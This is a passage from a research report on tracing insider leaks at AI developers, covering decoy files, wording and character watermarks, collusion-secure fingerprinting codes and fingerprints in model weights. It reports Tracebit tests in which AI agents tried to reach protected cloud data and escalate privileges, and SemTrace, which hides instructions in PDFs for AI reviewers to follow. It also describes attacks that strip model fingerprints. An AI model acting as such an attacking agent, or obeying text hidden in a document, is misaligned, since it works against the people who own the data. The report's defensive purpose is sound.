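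The system can mark an existing document with invisible or look-alike characters, or generate a false document whose word choices encode an identifier. To generate the false document, it uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to propose likely next words, and the identifier determines which of them to use. The checking software runs the same model to recover the identifier from the words. Raz and colleagues then added character marks to the generated text as a second layer.

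Every identifier in both versions survived ordinary handling and routine text clean-up. When the researchers deliberately tried to disrupt the marks, they could still recover 97 per cent of the identifiers in the generated documents. When they combined the layers badly, they recovered none. The check produced no false positives because it verifies each identifier cryptographically and doesn't depend on whether a text looks sensitive.

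This could catch an employee who pastes a stolen safety report into another company's chatbot for a summary. But that company would have to run the check, and a thief can avoid it by using a model on their own computer. A decoy can also be readable without being convincing. Raz and colleagues tested whether identifiers survived, and a training recipe written by GPT-2 would be unlikely to fool someone who trains models for a living. Newer models could write better ones, but an expert might still find the science implausible, however fluent the writing.

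### When an AI agent does the searching

An insider might also give an AI agent access to their account and ask it to find valuable files. The insider would then lose some of the advantage of knowing the system, because an agent without precise directions has to explore. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 test attacks by seven AI models on a cloud environment. Tracebit sells deception products and describes itself as "naturally biased" on the subject.

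Each agent started with limited permissions and had two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain more privileges. Every test included ordinary canaries, but the agent reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs. Canaries raise alerts but don't stop intruders, so this result doesn't mean that detection failed. Tracebit doesn't give the share of baseline runs in which a canary raised an alert before the agent succeeded, which is the figure a developer would most want.

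Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap meant to mislead or delay the agents. With all nine in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. For four of the models, this report alone cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents stopped early after accepting its warning.

In the Tularosa Study, by contrast, a false warning had no significant effect on human attackers. The AI agents read a specific claim about particular targets, while the humans had only a general warning, so the difference may come from the wording as much as from the kind of attacker. Tracebit also found more capable models harder to deceive. With all nine traps active, one model still reached an objective in eight of ten runs.

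AI agents make alerts from decoys harder to interpret. An honest researcher may ask an agent to collect everything the company knows about a training problem, and the agent may open a decoy while searching. The alert would lead to the researcher's account, just as it would if the researcher had asked the agent to steal.

### Thieves who know the files

Ben Salem's results should apply best to someone using a stolen account or an unattended computer at an AI developer. They may also apply to a contractor or spy who searches other teams' folders, though a professional could spend months on a search that the students rushed through in minutes. Ben Salem left out attackers who knew about the decoys, and many AI company employees would at least suspect that there are some.

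A developer would also have to adapt where it places decoys. In Ben Salem's study, about 88 per cent of decoy openings came from browsing folders and only 12 per cent from using a desktop search tool. Employees of a large company may rely much more on search. Bowen and colleagues suggested measuring how often a decoy appears among the top ten results for terms a thief might use. At an AI developer, honest researchers would use many of the same terms, so a decoy that ranked highly would also cause more false alarms.

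The 52 students who owned the computers in Ben Salem's experiments may be the more relevant group for a researcher who steals their own team's work. They planted 1,300 decoys on their computers and touched them only 41 times during about a week of normal use. The 13 students who planted ten decoys each set off two alerts in total. The comparison isn't exact, because the students had planted the decoys themselves, while a researcher wouldn't know which unfamiliar files in a shared folder were false. But a researcher who took only files they already used could avoid the decoys without being able to identify them.

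## Tracing a leaked document to one reader: theory and tests

Marks inside real files can identify a researcher who leaks them without ever touching a decoy. If the researcher leaks an exact copy, ten small differences are enough to tell 1,000 readers apart. Tracing is much harder when only a short passage leaks, when readers combine their copies, or when someone rewrites the text.

### Kinds of mark

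The simplest mark is a choice between two wordings with the same meaning, such as "about half" and "roughly half". Numbers can also carry marks without being false. One copy of a safety report might give a test score as 41 per cent and another as 41.3. A designer can widen the gaps between certain words or move a line break. Software can insert zero-width characters, swap ordinary spaces for special ones, or replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic one. It can also slightly brighten some pixels in a chart or photograph. Many colour laser printers automatically add a pattern of faint yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the time of printing.

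| Mark | Copy and paste | Screenshot or photo | Retyping | Paraphrase | Journalist's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or look-alike characters | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Spacing and line breaks | Mostly lost | Often survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Wording | Survives | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost | Survives only in quotations |
| Numbers and facts | Survives | Survives | Survives | Often survives | Survives if mentioned |
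| Changes to an image | Survives if the image is copied too | Sometimes survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Printer dots | Lost | Survives only in a sharp colour image | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Much of the table follows from what each mark is made of, but Raz and colleagues tested some of it. Their canary documents combined several kinds of mark, and they also tested each kind separately on 100 texts. Routine clean-up that a website may apply to submitted text removed either the special spaces or the zero-width characters, depending on its type. The look-alike letters survived until the researchers converted the text to plain keyboard characters. After that conversion, the researchers could still read the identifier from wording generated by a language model in 98 of the 100 texts. Retyping a document accurately should have much the same effect as the conversion.

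When a language model paraphrased the texts, Raz and colleagues recovered no identifiers at all, whichever method they had used.

That result probably makes wording marks look weaker than they are. The software needed the generated text almost completely intact, so it recovered either the whole identifier or nothing. An investigator with a list of ten hand-picked phrases can still use the three or four that remain after a light rewrite.

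### Narrowing the list of suspects

Suppose an AI developer sends an incident report to 1,000 employees. An editor finds ten places where either of two wordings would do, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give everyone a different one. If the whole report appears online unchanged, the ten wordings identify the copy it came from.

A newspaper is more likely to quote a paragraph. If that paragraph contains four of the ten choices, one version in 16 matches it (2⁴ = 16), which leaves about 63 suspects, 62 of them innocent. The developer can shorten the list with its access records. If only 300 employees had opened the report, about 20 of them would match.

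A second leak narrows the list further. Suppose the paper later quotes another marked document, again with four choices in the quoted passage, and the developer assigned the two documents' versions independently. Each innocent employee has a 1 in 16 chance of matching each passage, and so a 1 in 256 chance of matching both. The list shrinks to the leaker and about four colleagues. After a third such leak, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one innocent person was still on the list.

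This works only if the same person leaked every document. If two people leaked one each, about four innocent employees would still match both passages by chance, while each leaker would probably match only the passage they leaked. The developer would then have a short, convincing list of suspects that included neither leaker.

Small edits can also implicate the wrong employee. With 1,000 of the 1,024 versions in use, if a newspaper's copy editor changes one marked phrase to its alternative, the altered text has about a 98 per cent chance of exactly matching another employee's copy.

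Extra marks reduce this risk. Twenty choices between two wordings allow more than a million versions. If the developer assigns 1,000 of them at random, a text with one marked phrase altered will almost certainly match nobody's version exactly. It will differ from the leaker's version in one place and from a typical colleague's in about ten. Extra marks in the appendix won't help if the published excerpt comes from the introduction. If an editor could find a choice every ten words, each 100-word paragraph could carry the same ten-choice code.

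### Readers who compare copies

Two employees who compare their copies can see where the wording differs. In the ten-choice example, their versions would differ in about five places. By picking either wording at each place, they could produce 32 versions, including their own two. About 29 of the other 30 would belong to innocent colleagues, so the pair could frame someone without intending to.

In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw asked how a distributor could mark copies of software, documents, music and video and still trace a copy that several users had made by combining theirs. Their answer depends on the marking assumption, which is that the group can change a mark where their copies differ but can't detect or change one where their copies agree, so a good code makes use of the places where they agree.

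With only two wordings at each place, no code can remove all risk of error once two readers collude. The aim is to make that risk very small. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe the standard solution, which the mathematician Gábor Tardos devised. It has three steps:

1. For each mark, the developer secretly picks a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1. Each reader independently gets wording B with probability *p* and wording A otherwise.
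2. When a copy leaks, the developer looks at every place where it has wording B. A reader whose own copy has B there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points. A reader whose copy has A loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.
3. The developer adds up each reader's points and accuses anyone above a fixed threshold.

For example, if *p* is 0.1, a reader who shares the rare wording gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point, so an innocent reader's average score is zero (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0). The colluders' scores rise because the leaked text came from their copies. They can lower one member's score by using another's wording, but with enough marks they can't keep all their scores below the threshold.

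Tardos proved that the following number of marks is enough:

m = 100 c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must handle, ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent reader, and the brackets mean rounding up. For two colluders and a chance of one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 4 × 14 = 5,600 marks. With one mark every ten words, the document would have to be 56,000 words long, the length of a short book.

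The one-in-a-million chance applies to each innocent reader separately. Among 1,000 readers, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person could be as high as about one in 1,000. The code would need 8,400 marks to bring that chance down to one in a million.

### Shorter codes and their assumptions

Tardos chose his constants to make the proof work, and they are much larger than necessary. In the 5,600-mark example, the threshold is 560 points, while the standard deviation of an innocent reader's score is at most about 75. Later researchers found much shorter codes. The table applies their results to two colluders among 1,000 readers, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent.

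| Code | Marks needed | What makes it shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 5,600 | – |
| Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* | 1,315 | Scoring every place, not only those with wording B, and a tighter proof |
| Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* | About 1,120 | Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and accepting more missed leakers |
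| Blayer and Tassa | About 350 | Relying on simulations instead of a proof |
| Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009), in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* | 177 | Accusing only the reader with the highest score |

Blayer and Tassa argued that a distributor should accept a higher chance of missing the guilty, because accusing an innocent user is much worse and pirates tend to reoffend. That reasoning suits an employee who regularly talks to the press, but not one who sells a single training recipe and resigns.

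In the code that Nuida and colleagues devised for two colluders, every *p* is one half, so the developer flips a fair coin for each mark in each copy. The developer then accuses the reader whose copy agrees with the leaked text in the most places. With one mark every ten words, 177 marks would fit in a report of about 1,800 words, but the developer could recover them all only if the whole text leaked.

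But a developer that accuses the highest scorer will always accuse somebody. If the text came from a stolen backup or a person who wasn't on the list, one of the 1,000 readers would still have the highest score. Tardos's original threshold protects innocent readers however many people collude, although a group larger than *c* may escape detection. A developer that used the shorter code would be wise to set a minimum score as well.

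Larger groups of colluders quickly become impractical to trace. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), Tardos proved that the number of marks must grow with the square of the number of colluders, so doubling the colluders requires about four times as many marks. For a million readers and an overall error rate of one in 1,000, Nuida and colleagues needed 253 marks against two colluders, 1,454 against four and 6,815 against eight.

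The marking assumption is a bigger problem for documents. It is plausible for a film, since pirates can't easily reshoot a scene to remove a mark they haven't found. But anyone can rephrase a sentence, even one that is identical in every copy they have seen. Nuida and colleagues relaxed the assumption only slightly. In their version, 273 marks would still be enough if the colluders altered about one in 200 of the marks on which their copies agreed. *The Blob* (2020) gives a formula for marks that become unreadable, under which the code has to be four times as long if colluders erase half of the marks they can't detect.

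Raz and colleagues estimate that hidden zero-width characters can carry about two bits for every visible character, so a memo of 3,000 characters could have room for all 5,600 marks. But clean-up software removes all the hidden characters, including those that are the same in every reader's copy. This breaks the code's assumption that leakers can alter marks only where their copies differ.

A single reader can use a language model to paraphrase a document in seconds, without having to trust a colleague. So for most internal documents, a developer would do better to spread simple marks through every paragraph than to build a code that withstands collusion among many readers.

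### Marking with language models

Finding hundreds of natural wording choices by hand is slow. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tests an automatic method in which a language model rewrites an existing text while a secret key influences its choice among likely next words. Someone with the key can then check whether the words across a long passage fit the key better than they would by chance, though no single word is enough to tell.

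The best methods tested produced marks that were easy to detect in open-ended text such as books, while preserving the meaning. Most methods worked poorly on code, which can be changed in fewer ways because it must still work after the rewrite. Smaller models unexpectedly marked code better than larger ones.

For an AI developer, this suggests that a narrative incident report would be easier to mark than the training code, which may be worth more to a competitor. Somebody would still have to check that each rewrite of the report was accurate. An editor can approve ten pairs of phrases in a few minutes, but can't read 1,000 rewritten reports to make sure that "did not usually comply" never became "did not comply".

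Tracing a leak to one reader takes more than detecting a watermark, because every copy needs a different mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) shows how to do this by building a collusion-secure code into a language model's watermark. If enough marked blocks of text survive, the developer can identify at least one of the colluders. The software has to compare the leaked text with every user's code, which could be slow for a service with millions of users but would be trivial for a company with 1,000 staff.

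None of this prevents a second language model from rewriting the marked text. A mark in the meaning is more likely to survive than one in the words. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a mark from true facts to detect when someone has used an AI system to review a protected manuscript. For each copy, the method takes pairs of facts from the manuscript and selects one fact from each pair. The PDF contains hidden instructions for the AI reviewer to mention the selected facts at set points in its review. Another model then identifies which facts appear in the review, treats unclear cases as missing, and compares the result with the code assigned to that copy.

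This could help if an insider or a journalist asked an AI system to summarise a leaked PDF, and the system followed the hidden instructions. Someone who read the document and summarised it themselves wouldn't see those instructions. A developer could adapt the idea by putting different true details in the visible text of each reader's copy. One copy might say that a failed test lasted nine days, and another that it used three machines. But a short article may repeat only three such details. If each appeared in half the copies, that would leave about 125 suspects out of 1,000.

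### False technical documents

A false detail can distinguish more readers than a choice between two phrases. If an editor can replace a term in a training recipe with any of 20 plausible alternatives, three such replacements give 20³ = 8,000 versions. A summary that repeated all three replacements could identify one copy among 1,000, even if every other word had changed.

Researchers have built software that generates such details. WE-FORGE, a system from Dartmouth College, produces many false versions of a technical document. Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues designed it to waste thieves' time by making them work out which version is real, not to trace them (*Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, 2021). Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) presents the system as a development of the canary trap and says that a single patent can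 contain more than 1,000 concepts, each with up to 20 possible replacements.

WE-FORGE groups nouns that appear in similar contexts and swaps some of a document's nouns for others in the same group. In the experiments, it replaced fairly important terms but kept the most important ones, because changing those might expose the fake. It also varied the replacements so that the fakes differed.

Abdibayev and colleagues tested it with ten computer science and ten chemistry patents. For each patent, ten online participants saw the real document among 12 fakes and picked the three most likely to be real, with extra pay for the best scorers. They put the real computer science patent first 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Ten computer science graduate students did so 31 per cent of the time and included the real patent in their top three about half the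 time.

The fakes fooled most people, but the graduate students, who spent about 20 minutes on each set, were right on their first choice four times as often as chance would predict. An engineer who works on the method every day should do better.

Later systems try to make the fakes more coherent. In *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022), Hu, Lin and colleagues criticised WE-FORGE for replacing single nouns without considering the surrounding text. In one of their examples, it changed "nonnegative dictionary", a mathematical object, to "nonnegative sparsity", which makes little sense. It also sometimes chose a synonym, which left the secret intact. Their system removes whole phrases and has a language model fill the gaps, with a penalty for restoring the original words. More than 40 volunteers reviewed 1,400 fake documents, and the new system did better than the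 earlier ones. In *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues choose replacements partly by how surprising each word would be to a reader.

These systems have a more basic weakness against insiders. Authorised users need to know which version is real, so WE-FORGE puts an authentication code in each document that they can check with a private key. An employee who works with the document has this key and can identify the real version, unlike an outsider who steals all 13 files. To use the fakes as a canary trap, the developer would have to withhold the key from the people it suspects.

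### From a copy to a person

In the mathematics of these codes, a "user" is a marked copy, so a person who holds several copies counts as several users, as Laarhoven and de Weger state explicitly. A manager who receives a report both directly and through a team mailing list has two versions to compare, and could defeat a ten-choice code without an accomplice.

The probabilities also exclude events after delivery, such as the recipient lending the document to someone or having their account stolen. The staff who run the marking system may have access to every version, so one of them could leak a colleague's copy to avoid being investigated. If someone other than the recipient was the source of 2 per cent of leaks, the risk of naming the wrong person for this reason would be 20 times the one-in-1,000 risk of error in the code.

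Better records can reduce this risk, though adding more marks can't. If the developer creates a new version each time someone opens the document, a match will identify a particular session. Investigators can then check whether the account holder was in the building, which computer they used, and whether anybody else was logged in. Matches from several documents are stronger evidence than one, since a colleague who once saw a page on a printer is unlikely to have seen the others, but they don't rule out someone who regularly reads the recipient's email.

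## Tests of fingerprinted model weights

In a 2026 experiment, researchers told 10,000 fingerprinted copies of a model apart without error. They could examine every copy, and each had its own mark. But a developer investigating an insider may not have the stolen model, and its staff may all have been using the same copy.

### Marks in the weights

A model works about as well if many of its weights shift slightly. Uchida and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, used this freedom to hide a message in them. The developer first draws a secret table of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit *j*, it multiplies each weight *wᵢ* in a chosen layer by the matching number *Xⱼᵢ* in row *j* and adds up the results:

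bit *j* = 1 if Σᵢ *Xⱼᵢwᵢ* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, an extra penalty pushes each sum to the side that gives the intended bit. An unmarked model should match about half the bits by chance, so a developer that recovers all 256 bits of a message can be confident that the model is its own. If each copy holds a different message, the developer can also tell which copy it is.

Uchida and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which are much smaller than today's language models. The mark didn't impair the classifiers, and it survived fine-tuning (further training on new data). The researchers could still read the whole message after deleting 65 per cent of the parameters. However, according to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), deliberately writing a second 256-bit message over the first caused many errors in reading the original.

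### Secret questions

The developer needs the weights file to read a mark like this. Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the model's behaviour instead. They trained image classifiers to give prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs, so an owner could recognise a model just by querying it.

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted 11 language models. They trained each model to answer ten secret prompts, mostly strings of unrelated characters, with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Fingerprinting a model with 13 billion parameters took under a minute on one processor. In their own tests, the fingerprints survived fine-tuning.

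Ten prompts are enough to recognise a model, but few remain if some stop working, and whoever runs the model can easily notice strings of nonsense. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary English sentences instead and put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred natural-looking fingerprints before the model got noticeably worse.

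Their improvement came from how they chose the answers. For each prompt, they ranked the model's possible next words by probability and skipped the most likely ones, which together had an 80 per cent chance of coming next. They then picked one of the next three words in the ranking at random. This word was unusual but sensible, so learning it distorted the model less than learning a completely random word would.

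The random choice also limits false matches. If the developer picks each answer from *k* candidates, another model should give the chosen answer at most 1/*k* of the time. Suppose the developer asks *M* questions and claims the model if at least *m* answers match. For *m* above *M*/*k*, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is then at most:

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three candidates, 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

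A threshold of 60 allows some fingerprints to disappear. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues inserted 1,024 fingerprints, about 77 per cent survived fine-tuning. When they inserted 8,192, more than 60 per cent did. They also tested merging, which combines the weights of two models. In an equal mix with an unmarked model from the same family, 61 per cent of the fingerprints survived, but only about 10 per cent did when the marked model made up a fifth of the mix. On three other models, fingerprinting lowered benchmark scores by only around 5 per cent.

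A developer may still need thousands of questions because each could work only once. Whoever runs the suspect model can see the questions and may block them once the developer makes its accusation public.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer that never planted a fingerprint can still compare a suspect model with its own, but simply measuring the distance between their weights doesn't work well. Xu and colleagues measured a distance of 189 between Meta's Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model built from it, but only 145 between Llama 2 and Amber, an unrelated model.

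Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared the order of a model's parts instead. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are small groups of weights that process the input together. Their order is arbitrary when training begins, and fine-tuning normally leaves it alone. The test therefore has three steps:

1. For each hidden unit in one model, find its closest counterpart in the other, using each unit once.
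2. Check whether the counterparts are in the same order. With *h* units and a difference of *dᵢ* between the positions of unit *i* and its counterpart, the rank correlation is *r* = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)).
3. Convert *r* into a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

If five units match counterparts in positions 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences in position add up to 4, and *r* is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five units are too few to prove much, but a similar correlation among thousands of units would be overwhelming evidence.

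Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models. The p-values for the 69 related pairs were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, even for Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers also trained two similar models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test gave no sign that they were related.

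The basic test assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the model. A second version, designed for disguised models and models of different shapes, still detected a related model after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

Other methods also leave the original model unchanged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares how a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. Each fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. The test had almost no false positives among about 700 suspect models, but preparing its hundreds of prompts takes considerable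 computing power.

*SELF* (2025) reports that one earlier fingerprinting method produced severe false positives on some datasets, and that a dishonest owner could choose inputs that made an unrelated model look stolen. A developer hoping to convince a court should therefore choose its test and inputs in advance.

The larger limitation for an insider investigation is that every copy of a model has the same ancestry. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral descended from Llama 2, but their test couldn't have shown whose copy had leaked.

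### A different mark for every holder

Most early fingerprinting methods required a separate training run for each new mark. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider with many customers could need hundreds or thousands of runs. The researchers instead trained a second network to produce the marks. This network takes a description of a secret prompt and its answer, such as a user's ID, and generates the necessary weight changes in one step. They tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

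Nasery, Hayase and colleagues instead assigned secret questions to the copies from a shared pool, putting each question into each copy independently with a fixed probability *p*. To identify a leaked model, the developer asks it every question. Whenever the model gives the secret answer, the developer adds a point to every copy that was given that question. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

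In the researchers' experiment with 2,048 copies, *p* was 0.243. With a pool of 2,048 questions, a copy leaked by one holder should score about 498 points (2,048 × 0.243), while a typical innocent holder's copy should score about 121 (2,048 × 0.243²). Even when three holders combined their copies and tried to avoid giving secret answers, the researchers could identify at least one of them almost every time if there were more than 2,048 questions.

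Larger groups are much harder to trace. The number of questions that guarantees success against *K* colluders grows in proportion to 2ᴷ*K*ᴷ⁺¹, so the number for three colluders is about 20 times the number for two. The researchers expected groups to stay small because running *K* models for every customer query costs *K* times as much.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) describe the 10,000-copy experiment in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Liu and colleagues modified the router to choose a prearranged expert when a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

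Each copy is identified by a code with 16 positions and four possible values at each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small changes to the weights, one for each value at each position. To make a new copy, it adds the 16 changes that correspond to the recipient's code, with no further training.

Once it has the leaked weights, the developer can check which expert the router chooses or look for the changes directly. For the second method, it subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and estimates a coefficient for how much of each of the 64 changes is present. The coefficient should be near 1 for changes that belong to the copy's code and near 0 for the others. In the tests, the coefficients were above 0.9998 and around 0.0001, respectively. Both methods identified every copy.

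The developer can also try to identify the copy from the text of its answers alone. Liu and colleagues did this with 128 queries per copy. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codes and had no false positives on the unmarked originals.

This method's tracing was nearly perfect, but it also lowered the models' quality. The marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent and another's coding score from 55.8 to 49.9. A developer might accept these losses in a copy for a partner, but probably not in the version it sells.

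Colluding holders may average their weights to try to blur the marks, but averaging doesn't erase the changes. If two of three colluders have the same value at a position, that value's coefficient will be about two-thirds. Among 10,000 copies, Liu and colleagues could identify every member of groups of up to five with the 16-position code, and groups of up to 20 with a larger code. With only eight positions and four possible values at each, they couldn't reliably identify even two colluders. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several organisations train together, also found that putting a separate mark in each copy isn't enough to trace colluders.

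### Survival after changes and attacks

A thief may change a model for ordinary reasons, such as adapting it to a new task or making it cheaper to run. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well several fingerprints survived such changes. The table compares instructional fingerprints with their own method, SimPrint. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes parts of the network.

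| Change to the model | Instructional, Llama 3 8B | Instructional, Qwen3 8B | Instructional, Llama 3.2 3B | SimPrint, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on three datasets | 70–80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Four kinds of merging | 0–100% | 0% | 0–100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

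Instructional fingerprints did much worse in these tests than in those Xu and colleagues reported. Hong and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but the variation between models is a good reason for a developer to test a fingerprint on its own model before relying on it.

SimPrint survives because it doesn't depend on any single answer. It spreads a 64-bit identity over 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers. The developer puts the answers into 24 groups of eight, and an error-correcting code recovers the identity if:

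2*e* + *r* ≤ 16

Here *e* is the number of groups with a wrong answer, and *r* is the number with an answer too unclear to use. The developer can therefore tolerate up to 16 unclear answers or eight wrong ones. Adding the fingerprint reduced average benchmark accuracy by at most two percentage points. Hong and colleagues also have the owner register the identity and the secret key before releasing the model, since someone who chose the key afterwards could make almost any model appear to contain their signature.

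Liu and colleagues could also still read their marks after the model was altered, especially when they had the weights. After fine-tuning, they could read at least 98 per cent of the code positions from the router's choices. Pruning a quarter of the experts cut this to between 69 and 77 per cent, but they could still recover every code by comparing the weights directly. After quantising the marked weights to four bits, they could read at least 84 per cent of the positions from the model's answers alone.

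A thief could also use the stolen model's answers to train a new model, a process called distillation. Zhu and colleagues' test would classify the new model as unrelated because it has its own random starting weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how a model structures its conclusions on certain subjects, and reports that the fingerprint remained detectable after distillation.

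Fingerprints have done much worse against deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten methods that identify a model from its answers. Their attacks stopped 100 per cent of secret queries from revealing the fingerprint for eight methods, 94 per cent for another and 65 per cent for the last, while the models remained useful to ordinary customers. The eight included instructional fingerprints and the method Nasery had helped to develop, which had put 24,576 fingerprints in one model.

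The attackers in these tests held the weights and controlled the service through which the owner sent its questions. Any thief who puts a stolen model online would be in the same position, so a failure to match does little to clear a suspect model, although a match is still strong evidence. Comparing the weights directly is harder to evade, but the developer would have to obtain the suspect model's weights.

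### Decoy checkpoints and canaries in model files

A canary in a model file could raise an alert much earlier, when a thief loads the file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* demonstrates this with pickle, a common format for saving Python data. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. This makes files from strangers dangerous, but NVIDIA's engineers used it for defence. They added an instruction to look up a unique internet address, which doesn't stop the model from working normally. Thinkst, the company behind Canarytokens, sends an alert when it receives the lookup.

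A decoy checkpoint is a fake saved version of a model, with an instruction that sends a signal when the file is used. NVIDIA suggests giving the file a tempting name and storing it where authorised users are unlikely to go. The developer could put the same instruction in a real model, but then every legitimate use would also send a signal.

NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which store the weights and a description of their layout but no code that could contact the defender when the file is loaded. A developer that has switched to safetensors for security would have to bring back a dangerous format to use this canary, and a lone pickle file among thousands of safetensors files might look suspicious. The canary also fails if the thief loads the model on a computer with no internet connection.

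A decoy checkpoint can work without hidden code if the storage system records who reads it. The alert then comes when someone starts copying the file, and it identifies the account used. The decoy has to be about as large as a real checkpoint, since a 2-gigabyte file wouldn't pass for a frontier model. An old or deliberately weak model would be more convincing than random numbers, because a thief who tested it would at least get sensible answers. Automated software can cause false alarms too, such as a program that evaluates every new checkpoint it finds.

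Like other decoys, a decoy checkpoint is unlikely to catch an engineer who works with the real one every day.

### Whose copy the insider took

Liu and colleagues designed their system for customers who each receive a separate copy of the weights, but employees of an AI developer usually work with weights in shared storage. If 50 employees can read the same file, a leaked copy will have the same fingerprint no matter which of them took it.

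A developer could give each employee a different version of the model, but this would be awkward. Fifty versions of a 1-terabyte model would take up 50 terabytes, which a large company could afford. But the company would also have to test each version, load the right one for each person's work and protect 50 files instead of one. Researchers would find it harder to compare results, since their models would differ slightly. The developer would also have to prepare a new set of marks for each new model.

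Adding a mark whenever someone makes a full copy would be more practical. RAND suggested letting only 20 people make such copies, so a short code would be enough, and the company could link each code to a request. The developer could also give each storage site its own fingerprint. If a leaked model had the mark of a site that only 12 people could read, investigators would have 12 accounts to examine instead of those of everyone with access to the weights.

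Fingerprinting fails if an insider has access to an unmarked original. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner has the original weights and the secret phrases, but at an AI developer, "the owner" includes the employees who trained the model. Some of them may also have access to the set of marks. Anyone with access to both the original weights and the marks could leave the marks out, or make a copy that carries a colleague's code.

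The developer also has to find the stolen model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting methods into those that need access to a model's internal parameters and those that only need to query it. A foreign intelligence service that runs stolen weights on its own computers would give the developer neither kind of access. Liu and colleagues suggest that an owner could obtain the weights through a court order or buy them on the grey market. This is plausible when a customer has broken a licence, but much less so when an intelligence service has stolen the weights.

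| What the developer can examine | If all staff share one version | If each copy has its own mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No evidence | No evidence |
| The suspect model's answers | Origin, if the fingerprint still works | Origin and the likely copy, if the fingerprint still works |
| The suspect model's weights | Origin, even without a planted mark | Origin and the copy, if the mark survives |

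A fingerprint can identify an insider only in the cases in the last column, and only if the developer's records link that copy to one person. Fingerprinting is therefore better suited to tracing leaks from a cloud company or an outside evaluator that holds its own copy than from an employee with access to shared storage. If a fingerprint identified a partner, the partner's staff would still need to be investigated, as Mistral found when it traced a leak to a customer's employee.

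## Cases in which a plant or a marked copy exposed a leaker

In the two best-documented successes, a software company and a celebrity each had a particular suspect before planting anything. Both also needed other evidence to support their accusations, and the company's case is still in court. There is much less evidence that marked copies have identified an unknown leaker among many possible suspects, and most of it comes from the people who marked the copies.

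### Barium meals and canary traps

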